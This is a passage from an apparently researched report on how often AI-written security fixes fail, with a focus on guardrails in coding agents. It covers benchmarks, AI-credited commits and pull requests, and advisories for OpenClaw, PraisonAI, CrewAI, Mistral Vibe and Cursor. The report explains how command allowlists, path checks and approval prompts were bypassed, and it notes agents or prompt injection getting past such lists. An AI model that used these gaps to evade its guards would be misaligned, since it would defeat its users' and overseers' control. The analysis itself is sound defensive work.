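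The success rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as success. It is 26% for clean fixes and 46% if fixes that changed other behaviour are included, which is close to the overall rate that CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported. Among the fixes that Trail of Bits counted, 86% stopped the exploit.

1Password replies that it wanted to reproduce the limits developers plausibly work under, such as default tool settings, a capped budget and mistaken advice. In its article, which it says it updated on 26 October 2026, the company now concedes that these limits may have restricted what the agents could produce. It proposes testing whether stronger checking improves the results, but hasn't changed its main percentages.

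The two models under test also graded the fixes, including their own. The paper reports that these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time, as the security blog flyingpenguin points out in *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*.

The errors were especially clear for the Linux flaw. The kernel developers' first fix contained a small counting mistake, which they corrected in the next commit, but the graders used the uncorrected version as their answer key. Of 783 AI-written fixes, 248 repeated the mistake, and the graders detected it in only 24. Qi and colleagues warn more generally that researchers often assume fixed code is safe. For the Chrome flaw, the graders also passed many fixes that moved the vulnerability instead of removing it.

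The limits on the agents probably made the clean-fix rate too low, while the graders' known mistakes made it too high. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger, so 26% is best taken as a rough figure for difficult flaws under poor conditions.

Bad guidance did considerable harm, but the size of the effect is also uncertain. 1Password's article reports a fall from 31% to 15%, while Flyingpenguin, citing the full paper, reports a fall from 65.0% to 15.2%. The higher starting figure may count any fix that closed the flaw, or it may cover different prompts.

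Some critics of 1Password's paper had interests of their own. The paper criticises two fixes from Patch the Planet, a project to fix open-source software. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) notes that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in that project. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, also criticises 1Password's paper, partly because it overlooks earlier research on AI-written fixes.

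### Results on less demanding flaws

In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes in 24 projects. The crashes came from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and were not selected for being hard to fix. Each combination got up to three attempts per crash. After a failed attempt, the agent saw the error messages from the build, the project's tests or the PoC.

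The researchers then reviewed the 630 fixes by hand. The best agents fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%). Between 20% and 40% of the fixes that had passed every automatic check were wrong, depending on the agent.

Of these 145 wrong fixes, 55 changed the program's normal behaviour, which was the most common fault. 38 treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 had a check that was too weak or incomplete (some fixes had more than one fault). For a flaw based on the logging library Log4j, many agents wrote an allowlist of protocols for looking up outside data, when the correct fix was to turn the lookups off. Guard developers face a similar choice between filtering the use of a risky tool and removing it.

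In 2025, Claude Code with an older model fixed 33 of the same 63 flaws (52%), so the best result improved by 19 percentage points in about a year. The 2026 test used models available in February. The newer models that lead Endor Labs' ranking may well have higher success rates, but none of the tests described here includes them.

The contest's planted flaws may also be easier to fix than natural ones. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports on another repair system in the same contest. It submitted 28 fixes for planted flaws, of which 27 were correct, and 14 for flaws the organizers hadn't intended, of which only 4 were correct. The numbers are small, but they suggest that success on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that a guard's developers introduce by accident.

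Success rates can approach 100% when the flaws tested have a standard remedy. In a case study in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), models were nearly perfect at replacing weak password storage, predictable random numbers and unsafe database queries. But the scoring program only searched each answer for the insecure pattern and its secure replacement, and never ran the code.

### Flaws that resemble those in guards

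Most flaws in the larger tests involve memory errors, which are rare in guardrail code. CVE-Bench is closer to what guards face because its 20 recent flaws come from Python projects and about half are injection or path traversal flaws. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes how five models tried to fix each flaw from three kinds of description. Hidden security tests then checked their fixes.

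GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding in 30 of 60 runs. In at least 16 of the other 30, it ran out of turns or gave up without editing anything, which a developer would notice. When it did make a change, the result was correct about 70% of the time. The agents had only 20 turns and couldn't use a shell, so they may succeed more often in ordinary use.

A failed fix in JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, was harder to notice. The software's check against forged requests exempted certain kinds of request. GPT-5.4 mini correctly identified the exemptions as too broad, but removed the wrong one. The patched code passed all the existing tests, but the attack still worked.

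Tests can also be too strict. Five of the hidden tests at first rejected valid fixes that differed from the maintainers' own. Correcting those tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points.

Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, had a Gemini Flash model write 319 fixes for 64 Java flaws, and 79 (24.8%) were fully correct. The results were worse for the types of flaw most common in guards:

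| Type of flaw | Fixes | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input validation | 40 | 0% |
| Path traversal | 25 | 20% |
| Permissions | 20 | 15% |

Another 35% of the permission fixes passed every functional test but left the program open to attack. The model had to write each fix in one go, without running any code, so current agents should do much better. Most flaws had five fixes each, so the permission results cover only about four different flaws.

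An older study, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), tested seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In 1,030 runs, the researchers confirmed 170 "silent failures", in which the code passed the available tests but was still insecure. In 82 of these the agent left out a necessary protection, in 52 it introduced a new flaw, and in 36 it wrote a protection that an attacker could get around.

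Some of those weak protections are themselves small guards. One agent tried to prevent path traversal by comparing the text of two paths, as Ana's `text_check` does. Another added an allowlist of commands but still ran them in a way that allowed injection. A third built a restricted environment for running code, but its filters were too loose to stop known escapes.

The 170 failures are 17% of the runs, but that isn't a good estimate of the failure rate for GPT-4o mini, let alone for current agents. Bai and colleagues chose later tasks to explore the kinds of failure they had already seen, and they reviewed only code that an automatic scan had flagged. They also report that AI reviewers in some frameworks approved the insecure code, but they studied only failures that were still present at the end of a run, so their results exclude any that reviewers stopped earlier.

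These results matter most for a guard when the only evidence for an AI-written fix is that it stops the PoC. In Team Atlanta's test, 20% to 40% of fixes that passed this and other automatic checks were wrong, as were 39% of the best agent's in PatchBench. A similar range is a reasonable starting assumption for a guard. The risk is probably lower for a path check, which has a well-known remedy, and higher for a command denylist. Many wrong fixes only break something that used to work and don't leave a security hole.

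### Why human fixes seem to fail far less often

Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of security fixes, nearly all written by people, were incomplete and 5% caused new faults. Failure rates for AI-written fixes are several times higher, but much of the difference comes from how researchers measured failure.

The AI tests used harder cases than Li and Paxson, who included every fix they could find, many of them only a few lines long. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws whose cause was somewhere other than where the program crashed, and 1Password kept only flaws that needed a complicated fix.

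The AI-written fixes were also drafts that no maintainer had reviewed, whereas Li and Paxson studied fixes that projects had already accepted. Nobody has measured how often developers' first drafts fail on the same tasks. As an illustration, if 40% were wrong, and colleagues and tests caught and corrected nine out of ten of those mistakes before release, only 4% of the released fixes would be wrong.

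Finally, the researchers in the AI tests searched for hidden faults with fuzzers, secret tests and manual review, whereas Li and Paxson could count a failure only if someone noticed it, repaired it and mentioned the original fix. A count like theirs might have missed the 48 Codex fixes that withstood every attack but changed the program's behaviour.

Human fixes also look worse when examined closely. Besides the kernel developers' counting mistake, 1Password's paper describes a fix by the maintainers of the web server freenginx that let an outsider crash it. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. A fair comparison would run the same checks on human and AI-written fixes for the same flaws, or follow AI-written fixes, once maintainers had accepted them, for as long as Li and Paxson followed human ones.

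## AI-written code and fixes in real projects

Controlled tests end once the model has produced its code. In a real project, people may then review and correct the code and maintain it for years, and public records show some of that work. These records are more relevant to a particular guard the more likely it is that an AI wrote it.

### How likely it is that an AI wrote a guard

Several AI companies say that models now write most of their code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's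 president, put the share there at roughly 80%.

All three companies sell coding models, and the percentages depend on what is counted. Anthropic's 80% is a share of the lines merged into its production code. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments. Its chief executive had earlier said that models wrote 90% of the code on many teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the average for the whole company at about 50%. OpenAI has published a figure of 99.8%, but that is Codex's share of all the text that AI tools generate inside the company, including text for its lawyers and recruiters.

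An Anthropic spokesperson said in January 2026 that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). The evidence for OpenAI's Codex is indirect. The research group Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long each change to Codex's public code would have taken an engineer without AI. By their estimates, the 41 core contributors each did more than 24 hours' worth of work in a day on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1% in late 2025. Unless the estimates are far too high, the contributors must have had a lot of help from AI, but this doesn't show what share of the code AI wrote. Google's 75% figure covers the whole company, so it is only a rough guide to Gemini CLI.

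None of these figures is specific to guards. If guards made up 5% of Claude Code, people could have written all of them even if AI wrote 90% of the product. Developers may well take more care over security code and write more of it themselves. But a long list of command patterns is tedious to type, and OpenCode's developers had a model write theirs.

There is, at a reasonable guess, an 80% chance that a model wrote most of a rule added in 2026 to an agent from one of these three companies. The chance is much lower for a rule that has not changed since 2024, and probably lower for other companies' guards too. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Nolan cites a study in *Science* that estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python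 functions on GitHub in the United States. Both figures are probably out of date.

### Security fixes that credit an AI

*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of AI in published security fixes. It covers all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026, many of which link to the commit that fixed the flaw. In 448 cases a linked commit directly credited an AI agent, and in another 21 there was only weaker evidence.

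To find these commits, the researchers copied the histories of 7,643 projects and applied four rules. Two of the rules look for direct credit:

- The commit message names an agent, for example in a line that begins `Co-authored-by: Claude`, or contains a phrase such as "AI-generated".
- The author of the commit is an account known to belong to an agent.

Almost all the direct evidence came from commit messages. The other two rules look for commits that added instructions or settings for an agent, such as a file named `CLAUDE.md`. Such a commit shows that the developers were preparing to use an agent, but not that the agent wrote the fix. Two of the researchers then checked the results by hand and removed 29 advisories. The rules had flagged two human contributors named Devin as the coding agent of the same name.

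The 448 advisories are 1.3% of the total, but AI probably took part in many more fixes. Developers don't have to credit an agent, and some tools add the credit more consistently than others. Projects also often combine several commits into one when they merge a change, which can delete the credit. If Ana's developers merged an AI-written fix this way, the public history might show only their own names. The method also can't detect AI involvement when an advisory doesn't link to its fix.

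The credits may show little about agent software. OpenClaw had 629 advisories, more than any other project, but at most about 27 of them led to a commit with a sign of AI, because no project accounts for more than 5.8% of the 469 cases. AI may have written some of the other fixes without being credited. The count also leaves out any AI-credited fixes in Hermes, the agent with the 3,200-line approval module, because the researchers couldn't retrieve its history.

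The count is a minimum for fixes that involved AI, but the number that an AI mostly wrote could be lower. A credit doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote, and anyone can add one by hand. Some advisories also link to a test or a release rather than the fix itself.

The share is rising quickly. Counting both kinds of evidence, it was 1.0% of the advisories published in 2025 and 4.1% of those published in 2026. In each month from July to September 2026, it was between 6.4% and 9.9%.

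Many of these fixes repaired the kinds of flaw found in guards. Path traversal accounted for 10.7% of the 469 advisories, compared with 7.4% of other advisories published in the same months. Incorrect authorization accounted for 6.8% and missing authorization for 6.2%, both slightly above the comparison group. The percentages count flaws that developers were repairing, so they don't show that AI caused them.

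Segal and colleagues also measured how long GitHub took to review each advisory after its publication. The average was 22.0 days for AI-credited advisories and 19.5 days for others from the same months, a difference small enough to be chance. In this review GitHub checks details such as the affected versions, so the delay does not show whether the fix worked.

Li and Paxson searched the same projects for later repairs to older fixes. It is too early to do that for these 469 advisories, because 431 of them are from 2026 and developers often take months to complete an incomplete fix.

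### Security changes that agents proposed

Developers on GitHub usually propose a change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can discuss, merge or close. Two research teams both studied pull requests from AIDev, a public collection. It includes 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents (Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) submitted to 2,807 fairly popular projects, nearly all in 2025. The agents ran models that are now more than a year old.

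Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched this collection for security terms and used a Gemini model to remove irrelevant results, which left 675 pull requests. They ran the static analysis tool Semgrep on each project before and after the proposed change. The change added at least one new warning in 104 cases (15.4%).

The most common warnings were about regular expressions that an attacker could make very slow (36% of the 853 warnings), command injection (13%) and path traversal (10%). The first two figures are a poor guide to how often agents make these mistakes, because 289 of the 306 warnings about regular expressions and 92 of the 110 about command injection came from the same 15 Copilot pull requests, all of which the projects rejected.

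Path traversal is more worrying for guards, because at least 57 of the 87 path traversal warnings were in changes that maintainers merged. Some of these warnings are probably false, and Semgrep's standard rules miss many flaws, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' test on OpenClaw. The 15.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how many changes were insecure, and it doesn't measure whether the changes fixed the flaws they were meant to fix.

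Maintainers merged 354 of the 675 pull requests (52.4%) and rejected 219, and the other 102 were still open. Of those with a decision, they merged 61.8%. In the combined results for the five agents, 14% of the merged changes had a new Semgrep warning, compared with 13% of the rejected ones. Maintainers were therefore about as likely to merge a change that Semgrep flagged as one it didn't, although their judgement may have been better than Semgrep's.

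The reasons for rejection also suggest that security was seldom decisive. Rabbi and colleagues read the discussion of all 219 rejected changes and sorted them into 14 categories. These were the most common, along with two others that are relevant to guards:

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 38.8% |
| No activity for some time | 12.3% |
| New bugs or broken compatibility | 10.5% |
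| Poor design | 5.9% |
| No real benefit to the project | 5.5% |
| Failed or missing tests | 4.1% |
| Distrust of AI-written code | 1.8% |

No category specifically covers changes that left a security flaw open, though some of the bugs and unexplained cases may have been of this kind.

Whether a project merged an agent's security changes depended heavily on how readily it merged pull requests in general. Changes that included test code had about half the odds of being merged, even after adjustment for other factors. The researchers suggest that the AI-written tests may have been unconvincing. A merge is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the security of the code.

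### Comparing agents' changes with people's

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, read every candidate themselves instead of relying on a model. They found 2,598 pull requests with security terms and judged 1,293 to be about security. Their larger sample includes new security features as well as repairs. Maintainers had decided on 1,130 of these pull requests and merged 61.5% of those, almost the same rate as in the other study. The rate was 53.9% for changes that repaired a vulnerability.

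People's security changes were merged more often than agents' were, at 79.2% compared with 61.5%. Some of the gap could come from differences between projects, because the 634 human changes came from 198 of the projects in which agents had proposed security changes, while the agents' rate covers the whole sample of 520 projects. The researchers also didn't adjust this comparison for the size of the changes.

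A comparison of the agents' security changes with their other changes showed that size matters a lot. The study divided all the pull requests into three groups by description length.

| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

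The overall gap in merge rates between security changes and other changes is 15.8 percentage points, but three-quarters of the security changes are in the group with the longest descriptions. If the other changes had the same mix of description lengths, about 66% of them would have been merged, and the gap would be less than 5 points.

Description length is a crude measure of size, because some agents simply write more. The median description of a security change was 42 words for Codex and 421 for Claude Code. The agents also differed in how projects treated their changes:

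| Agent | Security changes merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 86.6% | 4 minutes |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 5.1 hours |
| Devin | 52.1% | 24 hours |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 18 hours |

These rates don't show which agent writes the most secure code. Siddiq and colleagues think Codex may have received narrower tasks. Copilot's pull requests mostly addressed problems someone had already reported, so its tasks may have been harder.

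A developer who decides within four minutes has little time to review a security change, unless they had already read the code before opening the pull request. Benchmarks can't measure how carefully developers review changes in practice. Ana's developers might require approval for every change to a guard, but that would add little if the reviewer spent only a few minutes on it. Still, the agents' security changes received more attention than their other work, averaging 2.5 comments each compared with 1.0.

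The gap between agents and people is smaller for code in general. Siddiq and colleagues cite an earlier study by Watanabe and colleagues, which looked at Claude Code's pull requests in 157 projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of pull requests written by people. The shares merged without revision were closer, at 54.9% for Claude Code and 58.5% for people.

Another way to allow for differences between projects is to follow the same firms over time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. It compared changes in firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same period in firms that had not. This removes the effects of lasting differences between firms, such as stricter reviewers, and of trends that affect all of them.

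After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Agents may write worse first drafts than people, or developers with agents may attempt larger or harder changes. In both cases reviewers have more to correct, and they would remove some of the flaws that benchmarks count. The result doesn't show how many flaws reviewers missed.

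Reviewers may also struggle to keep up. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. This is a harder test than most, because those bugs had all escaped the checks in place at the time.

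Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. They were judging how easy the code is to understand and build on, not how well it resists attack.

### Counting flaws that appear later

Acceptance rates show what maintainers thought of a change at the time, and neither study of agents' pull requests followed the code after that. A better test of AI-written code would count the flaws people find later, or the changes developers have to undo. That count would reflect human review and years of real use, which no benchmark can reproduce, and it would cover ordinary tasks as well as risky ones.

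A fair comparison of AI-written and human-written code would have to use similar changes. In Siddiq and colleagues' sample, agents' security changes affected an average of 30 files, twice as many as the agents' other changes. If AI-written changes were twice as long as people's and had twice as many flaws, the number of flaws per line would be the same, but each change would be riskier. For a guard, the risk per change is usually more useful to know, because one flaw may be enough to defeat it.

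Missing credits would make any difference look smaller than it is. Suppose a project has 100 AI-written fixes, of which 12 are incomplete, and 100 human ones, of which 6 are incomplete. If half of the AI-written fixes carry no credit, a researcher would count them as human:

| Group in the study | Fixes | Incomplete | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited to AI | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Not credited to AI | 150 | 12 | 8% |

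The AI-written fixes failed twice as often, but in the study they would seem to fail only one and a half times as often. This assumes that the fixes credited to an agent are typical of AI-written fixes. If developers left off the credit when they had rewritten most of the agent's code, the credited fixes would be worse than average, and the study could overstate the difference instead.

Public records also leave out drafts that developers discarded before proposing a change. If an agent needed five attempts to write a path check that satisfied Ana, the project's history would show only the fifth. That version is the one that matters to someone using the finished guard, but the benchmark results are a better guide for a developer deciding whether to accept an agent's first draft.

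Finally, the records include only flaws that someone has found. If maintainers examine AI-credited code more closely, they will find more of its flaws, even if it has no more flaws than other code.

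## Recorded failures of guards in deployed agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary software. But agent developers also publish advisories about their own guards, and outside researchers publish the flaws they find. These reports cover guardrail failures in released products and usually list the affected versions and the fix.

### One mistake behind many OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw, the agent that Zhang and colleagues used to test static analysis, has had an unusually large number of advisories. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted the 470 that people filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the program at fault:

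| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Code that decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Code that carries out tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Boundary of the container that isolates the agent | 39 | 8.3% |
| Everything else | 45 | 9.6% |

The third row is the command guard. (Its 77 advisories are not the 77 authorization bypasses that Zhang and colleagues counted, which could be in any part of the program.)

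Suwansathit and colleagues trace the command guard's flaws to one assumption, that a program can determine what a command will do from its text. The guard checks the text before the shell and the programs it starts interpret it. If they interpret it differently from the guard, what runs is not what the guard approved.

Three flaws that OpenClaw's developers fixed between 22 and 24 February show how varied these differences can be. The first concerned where one command ends and another begins, the second which program a command finally starts, and the third which options that program will apply. The developers treated these as separate bugs and fixed each one individually. For the second, they had to write a new module because the existing code could not represent the case.

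Fixes like these remove one difference at a time. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer denylist wouldn't solve the problem. They recommend that the guard work out what the shell will do and refuse anything it can't interpret. Alternatively, the harness could start approved programs directly, without a shell. That would remove the shell's part in the problem, but agents would lose shell features they use all the time.

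One of the February fixes corrected OpenClaw's list of programs it considers safe, but the same kind of flaw came back. *CVE-2026-53831* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw in the checks for that list. Until version 2026.5.18, the shell could again change the meaning of a command after the guard had approved it, although only someone already logged in as an operator could exploit this.

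Besides its guard for commands, OpenClaw uses allowlists to limit who can give the agent instructions through messaging apps. At least 13 advisories concern allowlists that identified people by names they could change instead of by the permanent account numbers that the apps assign.

For one of these lists, the developers had written a test to confirm that the Telegram guard accepted a sender by username, which was the flaw. When they fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed the expected result, so all the tests passed both before and after the fix. They also wrote a tool that replaced the usernames in people's existing lists with account numbers, because the fix would otherwise have locked out the people on those lists.

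Suwansathit and colleagues point out that each app used separate code to check senders, and that one shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. That is true only if the function's author had made the right choice. A mistake in a shared function affects every app, but developers need to find and fix it only once.

### What an advisory count measures

Some of OpenClaw's code was poor, but its count of 470 advisories in 75 days also depends on how many people were looking for flaws. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch in January, before it had a mature process for handling reports. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the rest of that month, and 247 more by mid-April as more researchers joined.

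The number of recorded flaws also depends on a project's openness and size. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, whereas a company with a private product can fix a flaw its own staff found without telling anyone. OpenClaw also connects to 15 messaging platforms, and each connection had its own checks, which could have flaws that a small harness with no messaging features can't have.

A guard's share of advisories is as hard to interpret as the number. In an early snapshot from February, the command guard accounted for 46 of 190 advisories, or 24.2%. By April it accounted for 77 of 470, or 16.4%. Its share fell by a third even though its known flaws increased by two-thirds, because researchers were finding flaws even faster elsewhere.

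Vendors also respond differently to the same report. *GhostApproval*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a problem with the approval prompts of six coding assistants. A user could approve what looked like a harmless edit inside the project while the agent wrote to a sensitive file outside it. Amazon Web Services, Cursor and Google fixed the problem promptly. Two vendors acknowledged the report and then stopped responding, and the sixth rejected it as "outside our threat model". Judging vendors by their number of published fixes would therefore make the three that fixed the problem look worse than the others.

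Most advisories record flaws that researchers found, and don't show whether anyone used them in an attack. One confirmed piece of malware for OpenClaw, an add-on that claimed to provide financial data, reached the computer by a route that the command guard doesn't cover, so it didn't need a flaw in the guard.

The counts therefore can't show how often OpenClaw's guard fails or whether it is worse than a competitor's, but they are better evidence of what goes wrong. Dozens of separate flaws with one cause suggest that another guard built on the same assumption will have similar flaws, even if nobody has looked for them yet.

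### Four repairs to one PraisonAI guard

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running teams of agents. It can load tools from Python files on the user's computer, and loading a file runs the code in it. PraisonAI is supposed to load these tools only if the operator has turned that feature on.

To fix CVE-2026-40287, PraisonAI's developers added a check for this setting in two files, but they missed a third file that loaded tools in an equivalent way. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, PraisonAI used the unguarded code every time it ran a "recipe", and outsiders could trigger it over a network. The flaw in the third file received its own CVE in May 2026.

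Garware (2026) reconstructed the case in *Beyond the Patch* by running three versions of PraisonAI with local tools turned off. In each, Garware replayed the original proof of concept and then tried to load a harmless tool through the path the developers had missed.

| PraisonAI version | Original PoC | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
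| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

A developer who replayed only the PoC on version 4.6.31 would have reported the flaw as fixed. Ana's harness has the same mistake, where the better check went into `read_file` but not `write_file`.

The last row looks like the end of the story, but the guard still had gaps. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026), from the advisory database of a software development platform, lists two more CVEs for the same guard, one earlier and one later:

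| CVE | Listed as fixed in | What the developers changed or had missed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40156 | 4.5.128 | Automatic loading of a local tools file |
| CVE-2026-40287 | 4.5.139 | Check added in two files |
| CVE-2026-44334 | 4.6.32 | Third file, missed by the previous fix |
| CVE-2026-47398 | 4.6.40 | Fourth file, also missed |

OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) describes the third repair as a "chokepoint refactor", which normally means reorganizing code so that every request goes through one place. But two places in the fourth file still loaded tools without the check. Garware's tests of 4.6.32 found no violation because neither test used that file.

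It isn't entirely clear that the fourth repair worked. GitLab lists 4.6.40 as the fixed version, but a table on the same page still lists the flaw as "unfixed", and Garware also called it unpatched in November. The table probably comes from the original report, written before the repair, so the version number is more likely to be right. But Garware chose not to test the fourth file, and neither database gives test results for 4.6.40.

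### How the second-path test works

Garware's method starts from the invariant instead of the proof of concept. The tester reads the code and the fix, looks for another path to the same operation, and tries it on the version that is supposed to be safe. A different input to the function the developers just fixed doesn't count as another path.

A guard can seem to work in a test like this because the software failed to start or the tester called the wrong function, since nothing forbidden happens in either case. Garware therefore pairs each attempt with a control, a permitted action that must succeed at the same point in the program. For PraisonAI, the control was to turn local tools on and confirm that the tool loaded.

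Ana's developers could apply this to `write_file`. Their control would be to write a file inside `site`, and the test would then try to write one outside it. In Garware's scheme, the two results give one of three verdicts:

```python
def verdict(allowed_write_worked, outside_file_appeared):
    if not allowed_write_worked:
        return "inconclusive"
    if outside_file_appeared:
        return "violation"
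    return "no violation observed"
```

The wording of the third verdict is deliberate. It applies only to that attempt, version and configuration, and Garware avoids calling any fix complete.

The first `if` is open to criticism because it makes the result "inconclusive" whenever the control fails, even if a file appeared outside the folder. Garware accepts this so that a broken test can't produce a verdict. But such a file would still be a counterexample, so a guard's developers should investigate it even if the control failed.

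Garware also checked the PraisonAI test by running it in 14 situations where the correct verdict was known. Two were normal and 12 contained a deliberate fault, such as a failed control, a missing function or a marker file left over from an earlier run. The test gave the correct verdict in all 14. In a separate check on another framework, Agno, an old marker with a fixed name had caused a false report of a violation, so the PraisonAI test now puts a new random code in the marker each time.

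The evidence for the method is still limited. PraisonAI is the only case in which the original PoC and the second path gave different verdicts for the same version. Garware chose the cases by hand, so they can't show how common such gaps are. The PraisonAI test called the loading functions directly, using a tool file Garware had put in place, and didn't reproduce a whole attack from outside. The separate CVE makes it fairly certain that the gap was real, but nobody else has repeated the tests.

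Garware ran five more comparisons, three on the Langroid framework and one each on Agno and CrewAI. In all five, only the older version violated the invariant. This supports the developers' claims to have fixed those flaws, but a second path would have been stronger evidence, because each attempt was a variation on the reported one. Garware discovered one of the Langroid flaws and uses it only to calibrate the method.

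The method also depends on someone finding the second path. Garware found it in PraisonAI using a published advisory that named the missed file. A developer checking a new fix has no such advisory and has to search the code, and Garware didn't measure how long that takes.

### When the version number is wrong

A security advisory can name a version that doesn't contain the fix. PraisonAI's advisory history lists 4.5.139 as the version that fixed CVE-2026-40287, but Garware opened the released packages and found that the check is missing from 4.5.139 and appears in the next version, 4.5.140. Anyone who installed 4.5.139 still had the flaw.

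A similar error affected CrewAI, another framework for teams of agents. Its tool for writing files could write outside the folder it was supposed to use. The official record, CVE-2026-37007, links to the change that fixed this but doesn't list a fixed version. Garware found that the stable release 1.11.0 still had the flaw and that 1.11.1 didn't. Garware also reports that third-party databases inferred that the flaw affected only versions up to 1.10.2rc1, an earlier pre-release, which wrongly implied that 1.11.0 was safe.

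The error may have originated in the official record rather than in the databases. OSV's *CVE-2026-37007* (2026) reproduces that record, whose description already limits the flaw to versions up to 1.10.2rc1. That may only have been the newest version tested by the person who reported the flaw. When a database then lists the next version as fixed, it turns an observation about old versions into a claim that newer ones are safe.

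Many projects use automatic scanners that compare their installed packages with such databases. A scanner that relied on the published range would not have flagged CrewAI 1.11.0.

These errors are much easier to detect than an incomplete fix. Developers who depend on a guard can look for the new check in the installed package, or run the proof of concept on the exact version they use. Either step would have revealed the error in both cases.

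### A list that grew without its path check

A guard can also weaken when no one is trying to repair it. Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, has a list of commands it runs without asking the user because they only read data. In September 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported that a change had added 31 commands to this list without the check that confines them to the project folder. According to its *Innovation Hub*, the commands could then access files anywhere on the computer without the user's approval.

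It is easy to see how this could happen. Imagine a harness with two lists, one of commands that only read and one of commands whose paths need checking:

```python
READ_ONLY = {"show", "count"}
CHECK_PATH = {"show", "count"}

def runs_without_asking(command, path):
    if command not in READ_ONLY:
        return False
    if command in CHECK_PATH:
        return resolved_check(path)
    return True
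```

If a developer adds `compare` to the first list but not the second, the command can read every file on the computer. A reviewer would have difficulty noticing the omission, because the new entry is accurate (`compare` only reads) and the existing tests still pass, since no existing command has changed. Mistral's code may be organized differently, but a reviewer would have the same difficulty with it.

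The mistake is possible because the list guarantees that a command only reads, not that it stays in the project. A command that only reads can still expose a password file. If the function checked the path of every command except those on a short list of exceptions, forgetting an entry would cause an unnecessary prompt instead of a leak.

Developers have good reason to lengthen such lists, since each added command means fewer prompts for users. Changes that loosen the guard are therefore likely wherever users complain about interruptions. To catch them, a test would have to try every command on the list with a path outside the project, and run whenever the list changes, not just when developers first write the guard.

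HiddenLayer published three other notices about the same guard, all about parts of a command that it did not account for. These flaws resemble OpenClaw's more than the enlarged list does.

### What vendors say before and after a report

A guard's name can suggest more protection than its vendor will vouch for. The term "allowlist" implies that only the listed commands can run without approval. In July 2025, HiddenLayer told Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, that other commands could get through its allowlist. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and quotes Cursor's reply: "The allowlist is best-effort, not a security boundary". Cursor confirmed a fix on 5 November, 99 days after HiddenLayer reported the flaw.

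Cursor added that determined agents or prompt injection might get past the list, and recommended its sandbox instead. Mac users could follow this advice, but Cursor was still working on sandboxes for Linux and Windows, so users of those systems had only the list and the approval prompts it was meant to reduce.

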